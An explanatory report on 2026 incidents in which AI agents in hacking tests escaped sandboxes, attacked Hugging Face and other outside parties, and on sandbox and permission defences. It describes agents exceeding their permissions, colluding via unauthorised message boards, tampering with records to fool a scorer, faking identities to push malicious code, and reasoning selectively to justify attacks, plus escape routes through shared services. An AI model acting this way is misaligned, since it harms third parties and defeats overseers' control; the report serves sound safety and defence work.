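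The research model had also received rewards in training for behaviour similar to breaking into another company. An impossible task alone does not make an agent do that. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a hidden program, and earned a reward by breaking into where the program was stored and copying it.

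OpenAI reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that agents had increasingly shared data with one another through unapproved channels. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was switched off.

Agents often treated each other's messages on the board as instructions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

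The agents' aim is less clear than their method. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it said the models had been trying to steal test solutions. METR concluded that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. An AI classifier judged the main motive of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It chose interest in the scorer for about 60 and interest in solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these judgments carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. In August, OpenAI said the agents had done it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

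Most of the agents already had a way to produce correct flags and kept going because of a mistaken assumption about the scorer, so removing published solutions from the internet might not have stopped them.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents also tampered with small parts of the records of their own work, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer.

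### How rare the incident was

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also says its commercial products have protections the test lacked. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and harness.

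That result is good evidence that a typical customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. There is less evidence that the behaviour was rare inside OpenAI. In May, weeks before the July tests, agents had left each other messages, reached the internet through the package service and used other people's exposed credentials. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's team that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least that month. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator rights over the package service.

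In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published in September, OpenAI explained that it had first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later came to see it as a result of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The intrusion was the most severe case OpenAI had found. Its scale seems to have been exceptional, but most of the behaviour behind it had appeared before.

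OpenAI and the investigators agreed that METR's investigation would not cover how rare the behaviour is, how it arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The figures for workers and repositories at Hugging Face come from OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication.

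Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board in the period. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it.

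The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It once failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR did not find it lying but could not rule this out, and warns that its own account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than the count of messages.

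Outsiders had pressed for more information before these reports appeared. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

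### What the case suggests about a hostile model

These agents were reckless, since many of them knew they had no permission. They came closest to hostility when they disguised what they were doing, but the published evidence does not show them pursuing any goal beyond passing the test and helping each other pass it. METR found that they often thought about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

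The second part of that goal makes it harder to describe the agents as simply seeking a high score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents. One agreed to a test after another agent warned that it would have to accept "permadeath", meaning it could not recover its task if the test failed. OpenAI's training in cooperation may explain this behavior, but METR could not investigate it.

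The package service would have worked the same way for a hostile model, as would the systems that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. A hostile model with the same skills and opportunities could have looked for something more valuable than a test score. The case is strong evidence against relying on a shared service that agents can write to and that has its own internet connection. It provides much less evidence about sandboxes without such a service.

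In some ways the test made an escape more likely than ordinary use would. OpenAI had given the models hacking tasks, removed their filters and started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Only a small minority of them joined the board. A hostile agent doing office work would usually have fewer copies to help it and less time to search for flaws. But its account might already give it the kind of access these agents had to break in to get.

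The incident may also make a hostile model look easier to detect than it would be. These agents overloaded the package service until it failed, posted their plans where others could read them, and set off alerts in June and July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. A model trying to stay hidden would have good reason to avoid such conspicuous actions, though that would make it harder to recruit hundreds of helpers.

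METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the July attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. The few that refused did not warn anyone outside the group. The incident gives little support for the hope that, when a company runs many copies of a model, some would report the misconduct of others. Copies of a hostile model would have even less reason to do so, because they would share its aims.

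The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured is less reassuring if a model is hostile, because instructions helped produce the drop and a hostile model could disregard them. After the incident, OpenAI also removed the package service from its research sandboxes, which closes that route whether or not a model follows instructions.

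## What models did in tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's agents had to break through a package service to reach the internet. In several other tests in 2026, the models already had a connection, and some of them used it against people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. The connection was a mistake in Anthropic's tests, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened it on purpose. These cases are good evidence of what a model may do with an open connection, but little evidence of whether it can get out of a sandbox.

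### Four incidents in a partner's test environment

Like OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's required a model to break into a target and bring back a flag. Irregular, a testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

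After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed some runs. Anthropic discovered the missed runs in August while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare, although Anthropic also found that one of its Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the worst of the four.

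| Model | How it came to a real target | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, expecting the fictional company to install it | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
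| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down, so it looked for others nearby on the network | It broke into one outside system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program | It recognised that the target was a real company and stopped |
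| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | It gained administrator rights over an outside system, changed the settings and read one person's details | It used up its budget of tokens |

The models took data and made unauthorised changes, and they did not need much skill to do so. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, they relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the activity.

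Mythos 5 had no easy route, and it spent most of its session trying to open an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software. At one point it tried to find money to pay for the phone number the account required. Anthropic wrote that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

After making its target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set it up wrongly. The model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, partly because the model tried to stop. However, the model almost never considered whether the machines it attacked belonged to someone else.

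Irregular also told OpenAI (2026) that, during a similar exercise, an OpenAI model that had been told it was offline exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's. The model found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The company had told the models they were offline, so the models had perhaps reasonably taken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined by then, had stopped without prompting.

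By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written. It now saw two faults in the models: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

Much of the evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulates the tool results, so no action reaches a real system. If a model attacked because it was genuinely confused about whether its target was real, it should stop when it sees clear signs that the target is real.

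Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers added signs that the target might be real, just before the point where it had committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as before. Telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

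The model could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Reminders worked for a short time. When researchers inserted a message that limited the task to the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which would also affect how it interprets new evidence.

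It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question came as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. At 234 actions, the model had written that the setting was simulated. At 44 of these, tools that translate its internal activity into text gave a signal that the setting was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools sometimes produce false statements. The reruns are also limited because they begin partway through a record of bad behaviour, which the model may just be continuing.

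Anthropic also reran the moment when the research model recognised a real company and stopped. In the reruns, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the stop reported in July may have been luck. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed the system from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent. In nearly all of those remaining cases, it only read data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Clear limits would therefore probably have prevented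 most of the damage in this incident, whereas Mythos 5 might have crossed them.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. Many training exercises use imitation websites, and the company suggests that this may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly recognised that the setting was not real and treated reckless or dishonest acts as acceptable for that reason.

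Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the second version because staff found it more usable, but is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Training with a wider set of such exercises gave a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

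### The UK institute's test

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In late July it compared two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the institute had switched off their hacking filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

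In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public software project to complete its task. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

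Agents in separate runs also contacted each other. One left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the instructions. The agents had separate sandboxes but could all read and write on the same public website, which served much the same purpose as the package store in OpenAI's tests.

The model tried to hide the malicious change, whereas Anthropic found no effort to conceal evidence in its four incidents. This brings the case closer to hostility. But the published reports describe the model deceiving outsiders, not the institute, and they give no sign that it had a goal beyond the assigned task.

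The models' behaviour was partly due to an error in the instructions, which in some runs made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. UK AISI does not think the error fully explains it, because models also went too far in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) later examined how much the model's mistake about its target mattered. During long tasks, a harness writes a summary to replace older parts of the conversation. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, all of which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, if asked, that the attack would do harm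 and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

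### Newer models in simulated versions

Both organisations then built simulated tests to find out whether other models would behave the same way. Anthropic's main test was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Another of its tests gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. UK AISI wrote 100 hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

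| Model | Severe action, Anthropic's hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox, Anthropic's programming and data tasks | Attempt to deliver malicious code, UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both hacking tests. The rates for the newer models differ so much between the two tests that neither can serve as an estimate of real behaviour. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted many acts short of delivering malicious code. Anthropic also used an AI auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real use. It has doubts about using the results to rank models precisely.

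In Anthropic's hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that attacks only what it believes is fake would be safe if its judgement were reliable, but the incidents on the real internet are evidence that it is not.

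The improvement after Mythos 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of samples. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they might be behaving better because they notice the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the institute's scenarios, stated in 89 per cent of them that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks were still out of scope, but these results don't show how often it would attack a real project.

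When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not complete an attack, they mostly wrote that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the test, but it might have if the attack had been easier.

Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight released models carried out the attack. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in exercises that encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a method the designers did not intend. That version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that it had rewarded similar behaviour while training its own research model.

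### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Anthropic and UK AISI warn against applying these results directly to models in everyday work. The testers had switched off safeguards, the instructions were incomplete, and the models were taking part in hacking exercises.

The missing safeguards make a large difference to what a model could have achieved. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of the model, would have blocked its three main incidents. But these filters check a model's work from outside, so they don't change what it tries to do. The models in Anthropic's July report still had their safety training. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without Fable 5's filters to invited organisations for defensive security work. A filter that looks for hacking may also miss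 an agent's misuse of access that its operator gave it.

Better instructions would have helped, most obviously with Opus 4.7, but they are a weaker solution for Mythos 5. OpenAI says that the institute's instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the open internet. An employer cannot list every system that an agent should leave alone. An agent that disregards a limit after three turns of its own work would not keep to it through a task of several hours.

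The best reason for caution about these results is that Anthropic had told its models to attack something and had assured them that they were offline. A company would not normally tell its office agent either of these things. Anthropic thinks the behaviour unlikely where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and UK AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But models still tried to leave the sandbox in simulated programming and data tasks that involved no hacking exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model than Mythos 5, did so in 70 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that some models say they are in a simulation even during real use, so an agent could mistake a real customer for an invented one outside tests too.

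The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack outsiders, but better evidence of what an agent can do with an open connection. A hostile model could attack without first concluding that its target was fake. It could also write the same justifications deliberately, and a reviewer would have trouble telling it from a model that had reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

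Most of the published analysis comes from organisations that made the models or ran the tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. In August, METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during them.

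## Isolation and restricted permissions

In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 often disregarded a limit on its targets after only three turns. Operators therefore need limits that software enforces whether or not the model complies. They usually combine several, because each one stops only some actions and they fail in different ways.

### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A program in a container can access only its own files and processes, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel.

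A container stops an agent from opening other files on the host machine. It fails if the agent can exploit a flaw in the kernel that the container shares with the host, or if the operator has given the container too much access to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel gives the agent control of only that virtual machine. To get out of it, the agent needs another flaw, for instance in the software that runs the virtual machine.

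*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models escape from containers. The researchers put a known weakness into each of 18 test set-ups and told the model to escape, without telling it what the weakness was. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still confined.

The largest models usually succeeded on tasks that would take a specialist less than half an hour, many of which involved configuration mistakes. On mid-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40 per cent of runs. No model in the first round succeeded at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared within two months of publication, did too well for the public version of the test to measure further progress. It could use 100 million tokens per run, compared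 with 2.5 million for the earlier models, so greater skill may not explain all of the improvement.

These rates measure how well models exploit weaknesses that the testers planted, so they do not show how often a carefully configured container has one. The study also did not cover escapes from virtual machines. But even specialists make configuration mistakes. While building the test, the team found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine.

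A small virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than a container does, and it can also start faster. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, a container took about 300 milliseconds to start and a small virtual machine about 100. If an agent ran 30 short commands a minute and each needed a new sandbox, start-up would take nine seconds of every minute with containers and three with small virtual machines. Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, but it relies on the machine's own kernel and isn't designed to protect against flaws in it.

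*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most users run these agents without a sandbox.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design for agents that might attack the sandbox itself. A second virtual machine handles all the agent's network and storage traffic, and the processor's hardware isolates the two machines from each other. The design slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15 per cent, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. The team expects little effect on typical agent tasks.

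### Outbound traffic

An operator can set a firewall to reject every outgoing connection except those a rule permits, so a dangerous destination the operator forgot about stays blocked. The block can hold even when an agent has taken over its own sandbox. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent that already had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the agents' escape through the package service as a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every request must pass a check that nothing can bypass. OpenAI's controls checked the connections the agents made themselves but did not stop the package service from making forbidden ones for them.

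Letting an agent reach a list of allowed sites makes it more useful but weakens its isolation. A listed site can receive stolen data, and if it runs visitors' programs, those programs can pass requests on to sites that are not on the list. In May, OpenAI's agents set up such a relay on an outside site, using web access the company had given them.

Lists of allowed commands can fail in a similar way. Claude Code used to require human approval for many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly let one such command run without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker could have used that command to take secrets from a programmer's machine.

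### Credentials and permissions

An operator can keep a credential out of the sandbox by running a program outside it that checks the agent's requests and adds the credential before passing them on. The agent can still misuse that program. If the program adds the credential to any request it receives, it becomes a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler, so it has to enforce narrow rules of its own.

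Operators need to limit both what an agent can do with a credential and how long the credential works, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it also removed the shared credential from new research work. On July 9, agents obtained new access tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt service. The limits on the tokens' permissions held when the agents later tried to gain administrator rights, but the agents did not need those rights to reach the internet.

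The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. It needs network access to install software, but may not need it for the tests it runs afterwards. Wang and Zheng's sandbox lets the surrounding software detect this change and withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

Other limits are much harder to write. An operating system can stop an agent from opening a particular file, but it cannot enforce an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data", because it cannot judge whether a sentence is sensitive. A second language model could judge this, but it would be as unpredictable as any other model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends translating such instructions into formal rules that ordinary software can enforce, and treats checking the translation as an unsolved problem.

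Another method is information flow control, which labels data by its source and restricts where labelled data may go. This is difficult with language models because they mix all their inputs, and nobody can yet trace which input influenced which part of an answer. The whole answer therefore has to carry the labels of every input. An agent that had read a confidential file could publish nothing unless somebody approved an exception, as under the military "no write down" rule.

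### Separation between agents

An operator can give each agent its own sandbox, credentials and storage. This stops one agent's discovery from helping the others and prevents an agent that holds private data from passing it to an agent with an outside connection.

Any shared service can undo the separation between agents. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on why test scores become unreliable, reports that in July isolation failed first between the sandboxes. A public website connected the UK institute's agents in the same way, so agents with open internet access are hard to separate even if they share nothing inside the platform.

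Keeping runs separate takes more computing capacity, because each run needs its own copy of services that many runs could otherwise share. It also prevents useful cooperation between agents. If they need to work together, the operator has to provide an approved route between them and guard it like any other channel.

### Full disconnection

An air-gapped network has no link to the internet or to the company's other systems. Even an agent that controlled every machine on it would have no network route out. But staff have to bring software in and take results out, and each transfer could also carry something hidden.

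Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes how the company has explored working on isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of the project to free staff for more ordinary security work. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main workflows under these restrictions. Staff ran real computing jobs in the prototype to measure the loss of productivity, but did not focus on the physical security that an isolated site would also need.

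Anthropic has started adding some of the required controls to its ordinary systems, and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". A service that answers customers has to receive requests and send replies, so it cannot be completely disconnected. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the doubts raised in May were justified.

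### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in August that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. The table shows the main changes the two companies reported that month.

| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code | Moved high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation |
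| Outbound traffic | Limits connections to approved destinations, with two separate sets of controls | Blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default |
| Shared services | Isolates, restricts or replaces those that agents can reach | Retired some shared internal services |
| Permissions | Stops agents' workloads from changing their own network limits | Reduced the number of accounts with standing access, and made internal services verify each other's identity |
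| Testing | Is building tools that use its own models to test the defences | Uses its models to look for ways out of its sandboxes |

OpenAI was still making some of its changes when it reported them. Most of Anthropic's changes to traffic, services and accounts came from a security campaign that began in April, before the summer's incidents. That campaign had overlooked the company's tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

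OpenAI restricts network access for high-risk and untrusted code with two layers of controls, one in the sandbox and one in the cluster of machines on which the sandbox runs. An agent that got past the first layer would still have to get past the second. High-risk work is not allowed internet access, even through another service, except to a cache that particular tasks need. Other research work can fetch live web pages only in cases that OpenAI approves.

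Anthropic also asks its outside testers to let the model attack the sandbox before the tests begin. The model checks the configuration for mistakes and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, internet access is turned off, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.

There is some evidence that models are good at finding security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its research platform. The models found a configuration mistake, previously unknown to the staff, that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This method is less reliable if the model is hostile, since it could find a flaw and not report it. Operators can reduce that risk by also using human testers and models from other developers.

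Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, though none of these led to harm beyond the sandbox.

These defences took time away from other work. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of the security campaign, and product teams had stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their security targets by early summer.

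Other drawbacks last as long as the restrictions do. OpenAI had given some agents access to the web and software packages because their work required it, and described its old controls as a balance between security and usefulness. Under the new rules, researchers need permission to use the live web in an experiment, and high-risk experiments cannot use it at all.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose a platform has three layers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to stop a given attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

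0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of a weakness that defeats all three at once, such as an administrator's account that can switch them all off. The chance of a complete failure becomes:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.005

The attack now succeeds about once in 200 attempts, 5,000 times as often as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but one that did not share it and failed 1 per cent of the time would reduce the attack's chance of success to about one in 20,000. An operator should therefore look for weaknesses that the layers share before adding another layer of the same kind.

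These figures are illustrative, but the package service was a real weakness of this type. It let agents bypass both the network controls and the separation between sandboxes. OpenAI now calls for controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent". Its two network layers will be less independent than they appear if the same staff can change both by mistake, or if both run software with the same flaw.

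Layers of protection are harder to make independent when an attacker can choose its method. Accidents affect each layer more or less at random, but a hostile model would search for a single weakness that defeats several layers.

### Many runs

Developers run tests and training exercises in very large numbers, so even a small chance of escape matters. If each run has a chance p of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is:

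1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 30,000 runs is about 26 per cent. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs, and the same rate would give a 76 per cent chance of at least one escape over that number. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 30,000 runs, an operator would need a sandbox that fails no more than about once in three million runs.

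An operator would need about 300,000 runs without an escape to be even 95 per cent confident that a sandbox's escape rate is below one in 100,000 runs. Those runs would also have to resemble later use, with an equally capable model trying equally hard to escape.

Real runs are rarely independent. Every copy of a sandbox has the same flaws, so a way out of one probably works for all of them. If the agents can communicate, one discovery may lead to hundreds of escapes, as it did in July. The formula gives the chance of at least one escape, but not how many would follow.

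### The December 2026 network test

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests that the failure rate for an ordinary company network may be far higher than 1 per cent. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Experts reviewed the security of its design, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

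Twelve successes out of 12 are too few to show that the model would always succeed. But if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed all 12 times less than one time in 20.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish a much easier range, which was small and weakly defended, with a planted route. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

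Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail several conditions that affect what the December result means for a hostile model.

- The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. A customer would normally have a more restricted model, but OpenAI says that its own research work often runs without these safeguards.
- The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.
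- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. An outside attacker would first have to gain that access, but an agent deployed by the company would usually start with some of its own.
- The internet was off, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. The models had fewer possible ways in, but also less to search.

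The extra access makes the result less informative about outside attackers and more informative about hostile agents already inside a company. It is good evidence that such an agent could extend its access through a well-designed network if it were as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra and left undisturbed. The test did not measure whether a model could break out of a sealed sandbox or send data to the internet.

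The institute considers the result consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both models. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that the institute's findings bear on the second criterion.

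Some researchers argue that sufficiently capable models will always find a flaw that lets them get past any sandbox or permission system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July incident does not prove this, since OpenAI's controls had left indirect routes open. It adds that operators can keep tightening explicit rules. If the enforcing software works correctly, removing a permission never reopens something already closed.

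Zero Energy supports the sceptics about company networks, because the models found a route that neither the builders nor the reviewers had meant to leave open. It is weaker evidence about a sandbox with a single guarded connection, where a model has much less to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise accepts that containment is especially difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

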